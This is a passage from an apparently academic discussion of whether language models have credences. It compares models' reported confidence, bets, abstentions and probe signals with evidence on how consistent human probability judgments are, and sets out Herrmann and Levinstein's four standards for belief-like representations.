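Keeling and Street are cautious about using a model's reports as evidence that it has credences at all. Models learn to imitate human writing, and people often write about how sure they are. A model could therefore produce "I'm 90% sure" without being in the state that usually leads a person to say it.

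Bets and abstentions provide a partial check, because a credence should influence choices as well as reports. The Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested chose to pass slightly more often when they reported higher confidence. This is evidence that their reports didn't express a state that also guided their choices.

It is weaker evidence that those models had no credences. Agreement among sampled answers was moderately related to the probe's scores in most combinations of model and question set, so the models might have had a useful internal signal that their reported confidence didn't reflect. However, the researchers trained the probes to predict how much the sampled answers would differ, so some relationship is unsurprising. In nine of the eleven usable sets of results on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where one worked did no better than a simple classifier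 given only the words of the question. At that layer, the probe may have detected little more than which kinds of question tend to be hard.

Even a probe that predicts truth very well wouldn't settle whether a model has credences. Keeling and Street point out that such a probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth of claims. The explanation without credences would gain support if reports, bets, abstentions and internal signals remained unrelated in capable models, even on questions that vary widely in difficulty. It would lose support if changing an internal signal altered all the others in sensible ways.

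### People waver too

People also give inconsistent estimates. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, which could only happen if many people changed their answers. Averaging in an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in somebody else's guess, and a second guess after three weeks improved it about a third as much.

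These were estimates of quantities, not degrees of belief in a claim, so they don't provide a retest coefficient to compare with a model's. But Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) similarly modeled probability judgments as an underlying level of confidence plus random error. They showed that this error could make the same judgments appear overconfident in one analysis and underconfident in another.

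Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, found a way to look past the noise. For any two events, a coherent set of probabilities satisfies

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

An individual's judgments usually violate this equation, but Costello and Watts found that the violations averaged close to zero. We would expect this if people's judgments were noisy versions of coherent probabilities. The same test would be easy to run on a language model, using separate conversations for the four judgments.

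Keeling and Street draw a comparison with people, suggesting that a person's credence disposes her to report numbers near it, although no single number reliably indicates its exact value. If so, we can't take a single human report as a precise credence either, yet we still attribute credences to people. Disagreement between reports therefore can't by itself be a reason to deny that models have credences.

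The comparison with people has limits because we have much more to go on than the numbers they give. They also take umbrellas, buy insurance and turn down bets, and their actions usually fit what they said earlier. The size of the changes in reported confidence also matters. If a person said she was certain of an answer and then gave it no chance because someone had asked her to be brief, we would probably conclude that she had misunderstood the question.

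Shu and colleagues expected a person to answer a question the same way whether the options were "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no". This assumption is reasonable, but it would help to give people the same set of rewordings as the models, because the right standard for a model's confidence depends on how much people's own confidence ratings change.

### High reliability does not establish belief

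A model's scores could pass every reliability test and still come from a habit. A model that always writes 95% has perfect paraphrase consistency, and it also satisfies Costello and Watts's equation, because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 is zero. That model has no reliability coefficient, but one that wrote 80% for questions containing a numeral and 95% for all others would have a coefficient of exactly 1, because every wording would produce the same scores.

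Simple checks on meaning would expose both habits. A model that writes 95% for a claim should write about 5% for its negation, and these habits would produce 95% or 80% for both. But more sophisticated alternatives to belief could pass. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a representation of what most Westerners believe could be as coherent as a representation of what is true. They therefore propose four standards for a belief-like representation:

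- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and rephrasing a claim doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Agreement between wordings is only part of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree and use earlier failures to show why none is enough by itself. One type of probe classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when researchers added negated sentences. The probe met the accuracy standard on the original sentences without detecting anything that behaved like a belief.

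Use is the hardest standard to test because it requires an intervention. Researchers have changed the hidden states that seem to represent truth and checked whether the model's judgments of true and false changed. For confidence, they could lower the internal signal for one answer, then ask for a number, a verbal label and a decision to answer or pass. If all three changed in the expected direction, the signal would function partly as a credence. If only the number changed, the researchers would more likely have found the part of the model that produces numbers.
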